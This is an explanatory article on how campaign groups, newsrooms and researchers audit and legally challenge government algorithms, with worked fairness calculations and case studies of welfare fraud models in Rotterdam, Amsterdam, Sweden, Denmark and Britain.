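# AI tools that let civil society audit and contest government algorithms

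## How outsiders audit and contest a government algorithm

A government algorithm is any rule set, statistical model or AI system that a public body uses to make, rank or prompt decisions about people. Welfare offices use these systems to pick claimants for fraud checks, police forces use them to decide where to send patrols, and immigration departments use them to sort visa applications. Many of the people affected never learn that software played a part. Most attempts to find out whether it did, and to overturn the results, come from civil society: campaign groups, legal charities, newsrooms and academic projects, and the people they act for.

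Outsiders mainly rely on audits, which systematically test what a system does instead of relying on its owner's description. The method comes from social science experiments on discrimination in hiring and renting. It drew wide attention in 2016, when the American newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that courts used when setting bail to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals more often than white ones. The company behind COMPAS rejected the finding and disputed the measure ProPublica used, and researchers have since proposed many competing definitions of fairness.

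Both sides of these disputes now use AI. Agencies offer the public chatbots, while challengers use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to go through files and draft requests. These models are trained on text and can read, classify, summarise and write documents. Some challengers use AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as web search or code and carry out several steps on their own.

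### Kinds of system

A challenger has to prove different things for different kinds of system. Some systems apply fixed rules written by programmers, as Florida's ACCESS platform does when it checks applications for benefits. Others use data matching, which joins records about one person from several government databases, as Serbia's Social Card registry does for people who apply for social assistance. Others use a model to give a person or place a risk score, a number used to decide who gets investigated, searched or delayed. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, for example, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Chatbots answer questions in ordinary language, and New York City's MyCity bot wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

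The American examples come from *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026), which sorts government systems by what officials, citizens and auditors can do with them. According to the paper, platforms like Florida's typically failed because someone had coded a rule incorrectly, and a challenger who finds that rule has most of what they need to make a case. With data matching, the error is usually in a record. A Serbian social worker told Amnesty International that very poor people sometimes had several cars registered to them that had long since been sold for scrap, and that social workers had known to disregard these cars before the registry was introduced.

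Risk scores are harder to contest than coded rules. An expert can read the weight that the Allegheny model gives each factor, but a weight isn't an error in the way a miscoded rule is, so a challenger has to measure who gets flagged and how often those flags are wrong. A chatbot's explanation of its answer is weak evidence because it may not match how the chatbot reached that answer.

### Learning that a system exists

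Challenging any of these systems involves five steps: learning that the system exists, obtaining information about it, testing it, contesting it before a court, a regulator or the public, and getting a remedy. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit*, launched in December 2025, is a current statement of the method. It draws on the organisation's work in Denmark, Serbia, France and several other countries, and is meant for journalists, community groups and affected people as well as specialists (Amnesty International, 2025). It is a campaigner's manual that starts from human rights law, because treaties already bind states, puts interviews with affected people at the centre of the evidence, and treats statistical fairness tests as useful but limited. It is also written in the expectation that audits will find harm. Readers who want to know whether a particular system works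 tolerably well will get more from the chapter on testing than from the rest.

The first obstacle is secrecy. Some governments publish registers of their algorithms, but these are often incomplete. In Britain, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps its own register, which listed 55 tools in 2025, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Public law litigation in the automated state*. Outsiders can also find clues in tenders, digital strategies, job advertisements, World Bank loan agreements and the letters that claimants receive. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, began its series on welfare systems by sending more than 100 records requests, which are legal demands for documents under a freedom of information or public records law.

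An AI tool could take over much of the searching. *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism* (2026), the Center for News, Technology & Innovation's review of 44 studies, cites interviews with eight German investigative reporters. They most wanted tools that would monitor many websites at once, collect untidy local-government records and detect when a page changed. But a search finds only what is online, and the agency may not have posted anything.

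### Obtaining information about it

Once outsiders know the name of a system, they can ask for its documents, code and test results. In places with data protection laws, people whose data it processed can also demand that data through a subject access request. A lawsuit may also allow discovery, in which one side must give the other documents and answer questions under oath.

Agencies usually refuse the first request for records. They say that the software belongs to a contractor, that disclosure would help people cheat or endanger security, or that finding the records would take too long. In Spain, according to Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025), it took seven years for the Supreme Court to order the release of the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with energy bills. In New York, Amnesty asked the police in September 2020 for records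 of their facial recognition surveillance of that year's Black Lives Matter protests. The police rejected the request and then the appeal. Amnesty and a local privacy group sued in July 2021, won a court order in August 2022, and have since received nearly 2,700 documents.

Agencies have a stronger privacy case for withholding individual files than for withholding totals. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits in which the agency released only counts of right and wrong decisions by group, with random noise added to hide any one person. The counts stayed accurate enough for auditing unless the sample was small or the noise extreme.

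This step is mostly drafting and reading, which suits a language model. Amnesty warns that agencies may refuse its long template request as too much work and suggests splitting it. A model can split the request in minutes, then read the replies, list what is missing and write follow-up questions.

What the outsiders end up holding falls into four levels of access:

- With outputs only, they see decisions, counts of decisions, or a chatbot's answers to their questions. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had no more than group counts when it investigated the fraud detection algorithm for Dutch childcare allowance in 2021, and its analysis served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination.
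- With documents, they can read which facts about a person go into the system, why officials chose them and what internal tests showed.
- With code or prompts (a prompt is the written instruction that officials give a language model), they can rebuild the system and run invented people through it. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, did this in 2023 with the family allowance fund's scoring formula.
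- With the model plus data, they can run the real system on real records, as Lighthouse Reports did in Rotterdam.

More access usually helps an auditor, but how much it helps depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models and had an automated auditor estimate how far each one's average predictions differed between two groups. Giving the auditor more queries cut its error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, provided it had enough computing capacity to learn from them. Letting it look inside the model cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Inside access mattered more when the auditor had to spot a dishonest owner who answered a query with the model's response to some other input. An auditor who saw only final predictions then did no better than a coin toss. These were toy models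 with five inputs each, so the sizes of the effects will not carry over to a welfare agency. The direction makes sense, though, because an outsider can measure a gap between groups from many honest outputs but will find it much harder to tell whether the outputs are honest.

### Testing it

Auditors usually test a risk score by comparing its mistakes across groups, mainly with three measures. Precision is the share of the system's flags that were correct. Recall is the share of real cases that it caught. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom it flagged.

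A hypothetical welfare office has 1,000 claimants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. Ten claims in group A and 40 in group B contain a real error. The office scores every claimant and investigates the 100 with the highest scores.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Claims with a real error | 10 (2%) | 40 (8%) | 50 (5%) |
| People flagged | 20 (4%) | 80 (16%) | 100 (10%) |
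| Flagged, with an error | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Flagged, with no error | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Precision | 6 of 20 = 30% | 24 of 80 = 30% | 30 of 100 = 30% |
| Recall | 6 of 10 = 60% | 24 of 40 = 60% | 30 of 50 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 14 of 490 = 2.9% | 56 of 460 = 12.2% | 70 of 950 = 7.4% |

The office can say that it treats the groups alike, because a flag is right 30% of the time in both and the model catches 60% of the errors in both. A claimant in group B can answer that someone there whose claim is correct runs more than four times the risk of an investigation. Both statements are true. The arithmetic behind them is

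false positive rate = [e / (1 − e)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall,

where e is the group's real error rate. With equal precision and equal recall, the group with more real errors must have the higher false positive rate, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. Suppose the office evens out the wrong flags instead, investigating 36 blameless people in group A and 34 in group B while catching the same 30 errors. The false positive rates come out at 7.3% and 7.4%. Precision then falls to 6 of 42 in group A (14%) and rises to 24 of 58 in group B (41%), so that a flag means something quite different depending on whom it lands on. Choosing between the two versions is a legal and political matter that no calculation settles.

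Drawing 100 names at random would catch 5 errors on average, against the model's 30, and would give both groups a false positive rate of 10%. The model therefore wrongly flags a smaller share of blameless people in group A than a random draw would, and a larger share in group B. Amnesty advises auditors who hold only outcome data to ask for a comparison of this kind. A random draw is also useful because the true error rates are known in this invented example, but a real office learns about errors mainly from the people it chose to investigate. If it has always looked harder at group B, its records will show more errors there.

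Small samples can also mislead auditors. Zaccour and colleagues built a model on the records of about 25,000 people released on parole in Georgia, and it treated Black and white people differently by about 7 percentage points. When they gave a simulated auditor samples of 1,000 people, more than one in ten pointed to bias against the wrong group. With samples of 500, one in four did. An agency that hands over a small extract can therefore appear cooperative while leading the auditor to the wrong conclusion.

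Many groups lack the statistical and programming skills for this work, but an AI tool can write the code. It can also do structured extraction, turning loose documents into table fields such as date, officer and type of incident. In one of CNTI's examples, the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used older machine-learning methods to narrow over 100,000 documents from regulators to some 6,000 in which a doctor had probably committed sexual misconduct. Language models can do more than this but sometimes invent details, so somebody has to check a sample by hand and measure the tool's own precision and recall.

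### Contesting it

Four legal grounds recur:

- Due process entitles people to notice, reasons and a chance to object before the state takes something from them, and in August 2024 a federal judge found that Tennessee's automated system for deciding who qualifies for Medicaid had breached it, as StateScoop reported.
- Equality law forbids treating protected groups worse, whether openly or through a stand-in such as a postcode, and it is part of the case that 25 organisations are bringing against the French family allowance fund, described in La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).
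- Data protection law limits what an agency may do with personal information and, in the European Union, restricts decisions that a machine takes alone.
- Lack of legal authority means that no law gave the agency the power to do what the system does, however accurate the system is.

Each ground for a legal challenge has gaps. The rule on automated decisions is much weaker when a human is involved in the process. Austria's Federal Administrative Court upheld a system for scoring jobseekers in September 2025 because employment advisers could override it, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. In Britain, a challenger may struggle to identify the decision to contest when the software only made a recommendation, according to Linklaters' *Do androids dream of judicial review*. Judicial review is the procedure courts use to check whether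 official acts are lawful. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, calls it "not well-suited" to automated decisions, as quoted in Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*.

Regulators can be quicker. After Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* showed that a Swedish benefits system disproportionately flagged women and people with foreign backgrounds, the data protection authority opened an investigation and the system was shut down. Publicity contributed to that outcome. At this step, the tasks for an AI tool are comparing judgments, matching the evidence to a legal ground, and drafting the complaint or individual appeal.

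### Getting a remedy

A successful challenge can lead an agency to switch the system off, reopen old decisions, pay people back, or only publish what it had hidden. Agencies sometimes drop a system before a court hears the case. According to Linklaters, Britain did this with its visa-sorting algorithm and the one that set A-level school exam grades. This helped the people affected at the time but left no ruling to cite against later systems.

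The agency also holds the list of everyone it flagged, so people it wronged may never find out that they have a claim. Those who do find out face the learning, paperwork and stress of dealing with a public body, which researchers call administrative burden. A language model could take on much of this burden by reading the decision letter, identifying the disputed rule and drafting the request for repayment. If thousands of people file requests this way at once, the agency may face agentic flooding, in which AI increases the number or complexity of requests enough to strain the agency's capacity to answer them.

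## Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam, the second-largest city in the Netherlands, pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 it used a risk score to choose which of them to investigate for breaking the rules. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address. Inspectors visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Even a small error could lead the city to cut the benefit, stop it or demand money back. In March 2023 Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an audit of the model. They had obtained more detail about how it worked than outsiders have for almost any other government algorithm.

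### Getting hold of the model

The reporters wanted the source code that built the model, the model file that calculates the scores, and the training data, meaning the past cases the model learned from. They described their method in *How We Did It* (2023), published by the Pulitzer Center, the American journalism funder that supported the work. They began by asking an agency's press office whether it used machine learning to predict fraud and what kinds of data it used. If the agency seemed unlikely to cooperate, they asked for technical documents first and the code and data later, because agencies that realised an audit was coming tended to stop replying.

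Rotterdam first gave the reporters the source code, the list of variables, the city's performance evaluations and its handbook for data scientists, but not the model file. The city argued that people could use the file to avoid detection. The reporters replied that claimants can hardly change most of the characteristics in the model, and certainly not their age, which had the most influence. During the year-long dispute, the city offered to make synthetic data (invented records that imitate real ones) so that the reporters could train a similar model. It also agreed to let them run tests on an offline computer on its premises and take away only the totals. Neither plan was carried out. In September 2022 an independent committee heard the reporters' appeal, and days later the city agreed to hand over the file.

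Rotterdam accidentally gave the reporters the training data. The city had refused to release it on privacy grounds and instead sent a web page with charts of each variable. The page's code contained the rows of data behind the charts, covering 12,707 people, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. Rotterdam confirmed the mistake and asked the reporters to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the reporters kept it under restricted access until they had finished their work.

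Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam gave them this much. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that a privacy group in the United States obtained contracts for a fraud-scoring product called Fraudcaster. The contracts required the vendor to test the product, but agencies refused to release the results.

### How the model ranked claimants

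Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 decision trees, with each new tree built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a person, in which each answer determines the next question and the last answer determines a value. Each tree had up to nine questions, and the model combined the trees' values into a score between 0 and 1. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018.

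Rotterdam's model used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of the person's last relationship, how often the person had emailed the city and whether he or she played sports. About 20 concerned language, and another 54 came from caseworkers' subjective judgments. According to the WIRED article *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), also published by the Pulitzer Center, the city coded any remark in the general comment field as 1 and an empty field as 0, so praise for a claimant's motivation affected the score in the same way as a complaint about it. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that their notes fed a fraud model.

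The training data had problems too. It covered people the city had already investigated, some at random, others after anonymous tips or in themed checks, such as one on all men in a certain postcode. About half had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample. The city labeled honest mistakes and deliberate fraud the same way. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, whereas a representative set would have had about 880.

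Each year Rotterdam ranked everyone on welfare by risk score and treated the top 10%, about 3,000 people, as high risk. It typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 of them, because it skipped some it had checked recently. The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection, but Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance data for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". These assessments are hard to reconcile. If the city's figure refers to the share of investigations that find a breach, 100 investigations would find about 32 breaches using the model and 21 using random selection. That would be a real gain, but about two in three investigations would still be of people who had broken no rule.

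### Changing one attribute at a time

Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe their audit in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. They used the city's own cut-off, counting the top 10% of scores in the training data as high risk, and ran two tests on each variable.

The first test compared the real people in the data, for example by checking whether the model flagged a larger share of women than of men. Such a difference may have nothing to do with gender itself, since women in the data might also be younger or poorer. For the second test, the reporters scored two copies of the whole dataset that were identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other. Any difference between a person's two scores could then come only from gender.

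Some variables can't change alone, since a person recorded as having no children can't have two children in another field. The reporters found more than 130 such rules by reading the city's source code and the data, and changed linked variables together when testing the model. They repeated the tests on synthetic data and with other cut-offs, and got mostly similar results.

The model flagged about 2.2 times as many people when the reporters changed the data to give everyone poor Dutch as when they gave everyone good Dutch. Age mattered more than any other single variable. Changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. Young people scored highest, a pattern the model had learned from very few examples.

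The results for parents and women show why the reporters needed both tests. Among the real people in the data, the high-risk group contained almost 1.7 times as many parents as their share of the data would predict. When the reporters changed only parenthood, making everyone a parent of one child, the ratio was only 1.09. Most of the parents' disadvantage therefore came from things that tend to go with having children, such as having been in a relationship. By contrast, women's real scores averaged only 0.01 above men's, but the gap grew to almost 0.02 when only gender differed. Some other trait, perhaps better Dutch, had partly offset the penalty for being a woman. In that second test, the model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men.

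The reporters then combined attributes into invented people based on claimants they had interviewed. One of them, "Sara", is a single mother with money problems. The table starts with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changes his attributes step by step until they match hers. A higher rank means a higher risk, and anyone ranked above 27,000 could expect an investigation.

| Profile | Places gained | Rank out of 30,000 |
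|---|---|---|
| Typical man, aged 30 | | 16,815 |
| Woman instead of man | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

A second invented claimant, "Yusef", gets almost the same rank. Speaking Arabic but not Dutch moves the typical man up 3,396 places, sharing a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood adds 5,245, and a caseworker's doubts about his job prospects add 3,290. When the reporters gave everyone in the data the traits of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when it scored everyone as a single Dutch man.

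The ranks are approximate because the reporters didn't have the city's actual list. They generated 30,000 scores from the average and spread that Rotterdam had given them and ranked their invented people among those. The effect of changing a man's gender to female would also vary from the 4,542 places found here, because the model's trees check different variables depending on the results of earlier checks.

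The city withheld the labels showing which people in the data had broken a rule, so the reporters couldn't calculate precision, recall or false positive rates, or tell whether young people or parents broke the rules more often. Their audit showed that the model singled out certain groups, partly because of the attributes that define those groups. For language, this may be enough to establish discrimination in law, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had already concluded that selecting people for checks on the basis of language is indirect discrimination by origin.

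### What Rotterdam said and did

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, before the reporters audited it. That year the city's own audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, criticised the model in *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"). It found that nobody was clearly responsible for the model's fairness, that claimants couldn't see what part the model had played in their selection, and that low literacy could act as a proxy for another characteristic and bias the results. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) wrongly credits the reporters with forcing the suspension.

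Rotterdam called the reporters' findings "pertinent, instructive and partly recognizable". Officials said they had reached similar conclusions in their own tests, had changed the variables four times and had come to see the Dutch-language variables as an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. They defended the aim of the checks. Claimants must report changes in their income or household, and the longer a change goes unnoticed, the more they may have to pay back.

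Rotterdam planned to replace the model but then gave up. In the model's public Algorithm Register entry, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city explains that it couldn't rule out that some variables were related to nationality or origin. The entry also states that the model did not process age, but the version that the reporters tested did. The audit office looked again in 2024 and was less critical. According to Gemeente.nu, a news site for Dutch local government, Rotterdam had by then set up rules for approving algorithms and listed 20 in its register, but the auditors counted more than 60 that might be risky. Their main complaint was that civil servants were making ethical choices that belong to elected politicians.

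### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. Its officials knew that a court had stopped SyRI, a national system for profiling benefit claimants, in 2020, and that the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 because the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. When Lighthouse asked Amsterdam for its documents and code in early 2023, the city complied at once.

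Amsterdam's Smart Check model scored new welfare applications. Normally a caseworker reads each one and passes anything suspicious to an investigator, who finds nothing wrong in more than half of cases. The model was meant to take over that first reading, so that the city would investigate fewer people and more of the investigations would be justified. Officials estimated that it would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

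Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised a score. Amsterdam trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics that included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and it excluded postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

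The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the plan, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that represents welfare recipients, did not. Its objections led the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

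### Why the error measures conflict

Amsterdam had to decide what a fair model would equalise. In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the reporters give figures for the original model, before any correction:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
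| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but worse for Dutch applicants by the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The city chose the second measure, the share of each whole group that it wrongly investigated, because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. It regarded the last measure as mainly a matter of efficiency.

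The share of applicants who warranted an investigation can be calculated from the table. Wrong flags fell on 13.7% of all Dutch applicants and on 25.9% of those who needed no investigation, so about 53% of Dutch applicants needed none (13.7 divided by 25.9) and about 47% warranted one. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants gives about 60% and 40%. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants, so the 47% and 40% describe the city's test cases, not applicants in general.

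Suppose the city had met its goal exactly and wrongly flagged 120 of every 1,000 applicants in each group. About 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants needed no investigation, so their false positive rate would have been 23%. Only about 400 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants needed none, so their rate would have been 30%. A non-Dutch applicant with a correct application would still have been more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one. If the city had instead set both false positive rates at 30%, it would have wrongly flagged about 159 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 120 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and its chosen measure would have shown bias against the Dutch.

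As with the hypothetical welfare office, the fairness measures conflict because the groups have different underlying rates. Lighthouse overstates the conflict when it says that reducing bias by one measure will always increase it by another. The groups cannot be equal on every measure at once, but a more accurate model makes fewer wrong flags of any kind and can narrow several gaps together. Amsterdam's correction did not narrow the gaps together, and the gap in how often flags were wrong grew substantially.

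### The correction and the live pilot

Amsterdam first tested Smart Check on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

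The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and more often wrongly investigated women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more among cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened whatever link the model had learned between traits common among non-Western applicants and a bad application. After retraining, the two groups had almost the same share of wrong flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants got wider. The city later said it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

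Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials that reweighting by nationality could leave biases against smaller groups, such as migrant women. He also objected to judging people by the past behaviour of others, which reweighting cannot change.

Smart Check went live for about three months in the spring or summer of 2023 (the city and Lighthouse give different months) and scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, which reversed its earlier bias.

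Lighthouse attributes the extra flags to the training data, in which more than half of the cases deserved investigation, far more than among ordinary applicants. The scores were therefore too high for the cut-off, which the city could have raised. The reversal is harder to explain. The pilot's applicants may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that made the new weights unsuitable. Chance may also have played a part, since the pilot was not much larger than the samples that misled the simulated auditor in Zaccour and colleagues' study.

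Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council he would have found it hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted another 12 months to refine it. The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said Amsterdam would not use AI to assess applicants again.

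Applications went back to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The criticism is fair, although it is also easier to leave a caseworker's bias alone than to build it into software that scores every applicant. The city has several times postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. In its public Algorithm Register entry for the model, *Researchworthiness*, the city lists Smart Check as out of use but still claims that it assesses applications better than staff and treats groups more equally, which the pilot contradicted.

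### What took months, and what AI could do

The reporters spent almost two years collecting the Rotterdam materials. They spent months looking for people willing to talk about being investigated, many of whom were afraid of losing their benefits. Three reporters sat in on mothers' groups for weeks. Some claimants used data protection law to request their own scores and find out whether the model had selected them for investigation. Academics reviewed the method before and after the tests, and the city had three weeks to respond.

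Amsterdam cooperated, but the tests took eight months. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters designed the tests and officials ran them, returning only totals for eight characteristics, such as gender and citizenship. Lighthouse considers this a possible template for other audits. It requires trusting the city, which could have supplied false numbers. The reporters saw no sign that it had, but officials couldn't fully reproduce their own earlier results.

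AI coding agents would help most with the programming. The Rotterdam audit required finding the 130 linked-variable rules in the city's code, producing altered copies of the data for 315 variables, and building the synthetic dataset. An agent could do much of this in far less time, but a person would need to check its work closely, because missing one rule fills the test data with people who could not exist. The audit also depended on the city releasing the model file, which an agent could not have made happen.

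Nobody appears to have repeated an audit of this kind with AI coding agents. Lighthouse published its code, its results and the materials for testing the Rotterdam model, so anyone could start such an audit without a new records request.

### Sweden and Denmark

In Sweden the reporters never obtained the model. Försäkringskassan, the social insurance agency, used machine learning to pick out suspicious claims for a benefit that pays parents who stay home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes how the agency rejected nearly all of the reporters' requests over three years and even refused to give them figures already published in its annual reports. The agency's official watchdog had examined the model in a 2018 report, using the watchdog's own dataset. The reporters instead obtained that dataset, which covered more than 6,000 people whom the model had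 flagged in 2017.

This gave them less information about how the model worked than they had for Rotterdam, but more about its mistakes. They found that the model flagged too many women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a degree, and that it was more likely to flag people in these groups who had done nothing wrong. The official in charge of the model denied wrongdoing and argued that an investigation does not disadvantage anyone, because a human makes the final decision.

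The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened its inquiry in June 2025, and Försäkringskassan stopped using the model that summer. IMY closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). Försäkringskassan told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to check it against the EU's new AI law (*Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*). It also said that employers now send it data on absences, which it expects to be fairly accurate.

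In Denmark, Amnesty International studied the national benefits agency's fraud models between 2022 and 2024, starting with laws, published reports and the agency's own documents, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network. Lighthouse and WIRED had obtained documents showing models that profiled claimants by traits including nationality. The agency had increased the number of state databases it could search from three to nine. In November 2024 Amnesty warned that the system risked discriminating against disabled people, migrants and refugees. It is unclear what has happened to the models since.

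Sweden may be moving towards more profiling. In February 2026, Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter (2026), the national human rights institute, warned about a proposal that would let the welfare authorities process more personal data to choose whom to check. Försäkringskassan supports the proposal, and wrote in a March 2026 report to the government that it still uses data-driven methods for various kinds of checks.

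## Records requests for welfare algorithms in Britain and Spain

Few outsiders obtain the model itself, as the Rotterdam reporters did. Most have to work from documents and whatever an agency leaves visible when it withholds the rest. In Britain, people have spent years asking the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the welfare ministry, how it looks for fraud. In Spain, the watchdog group Civio went to court for the source code of BOSCO, the energy-bill program.

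### Fifty-one requests to the British welfare ministry

Under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, an agency has 20 working days to answer a records request. Someone unhappy with the answer can ask for an internal review, in which another official looks at the decision, and can then complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator. Many people send requests through WhatDoTheyKnow, a website run by the British civic technology group mySociety. The site publishes the requests and replies, and people have used it for more than a million requests.

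For *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, a University of Edinburgh study, Currie and Spring (2025) searched that archive for requests to the DWP about fraud and algorithms, machine learning or AI. They found 51, sent between April 2018 and December 2024. They read the correspondence in date order, along with 44 internal documents the DWP had released and the annual reports and news articles that prompted the requests.

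| Period and main subject | Requests | Answered in full | Answered in part | Refused | No information held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022, data matching and early analytics | 21 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 2022–2023, the first risk model | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023–2025, four more models | 18 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| All | 51 | 7 (14%) | 24 (47%) | 16 (31%) | 4 (8%) |

The full answers mostly covered minor matters. Three were about a service that looks for mismatched records, and three others contained general guidance or a glossary of data terms.

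When the DWP refused, it usually cited Section 31 of the Act, which lets an agency withhold information if releasing it would make the law harder to enforce. The DWP argues that fraudsters could use the information to get around its checks. Other times it cited national security, commercial interests or the cost of finding the records. It turned down one request for its fraud investigators' staff guide as vexatious. The guide was on the government's website until 2024, and in 2023 the DWP had referred another requester to it.

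Requests that named a document worked better than general questions about AI. Between 2019 and 2021, four such requests produced data-sharing agreements and other internal papers with few redactions. From 2020, when people began asking about a new risk-analysis service called IRIS, the DWP relied on Section 31 much more often. The best wording also depends on the country. At a mySociety event, Gabriel Geiger of Lighthouse Reports said that a British request can ask an open question, such as what a program is called, but a Dutch one has to ask for a specific document. He had wasted a lot of time sending the same template to several countries.

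In four cases the DWP released documents only after the requester complained to the regulator. One person asked in February 2022 for the data protection impact assessments of IRIS, which set out the system's privacy risks. About a year later the DWP released eight, heavily blacked out. It told another person, who had asked for documents about AI safeguards, that they were already public, but released five impact assessments after a complaint. People who accepted the first refusal got nothing, even when they had asked for the same document as someone who complained.

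The study covers only requests made through WhatDoTheyKnow, so it misses any sent directly to the DWP. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Automating Universal Credit research cited in major reports*, Currie and Spring worked on the study with the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which published its own report on the same subject that month. So the two reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

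### What the documents revealed

Agencies sometimes refuse to release a document that is harmless on its own because someone could combine it with other public information to do damage, a risk they call the mosaic effect. Currie and Spring call their own method a "good faith mosaic" because they combined the released documents to inform the public.

The documents show that the DWP matches claimants' records against those of other bodies. It uses the Land Registry to find undeclared property, the driver licensing agency to check who lives in a household, and the tax authority for earnings and pensions. It uses the Student Loans Company to find students, who are generally ineligible for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. It also uses a credit reference agency to look for undeclared partners.

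The DWP has also built at least five models that give claims a risk score. Four of them, which were still pilots when people asked about them, look for undeclared partners, wrong self-employed earnings, wrong housing claims and undeclared savings. The fifth, the Advances model, has been in use since May 2022. It scores applications for loans to cover the weeks before a first Universal Credit payment, and the DWP trained it on past applications. Staff either approve a high-scoring application or ask for more information.

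Staff also receive a random sample of applications that the model did not score as high risk, without knowing which ones they are. The DWP can therefore compare flagged and unflagged claims to estimate the model's recall and false positive rate, but it has refused to release the error rate.

In 2022 the MP Kate Osamor described 29 of her constituents, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria, whose benefits had stopped while the DWP's Risk Review Team looked at their claims. That team works from data matching and doesn't use the Advances model. In answer to her question in Parliament, the government said it had suspended 177,638 claims and reinstated 7,221, or about 4%. The share could be low because most of the suspensions were right, or because few people managed to contest them.

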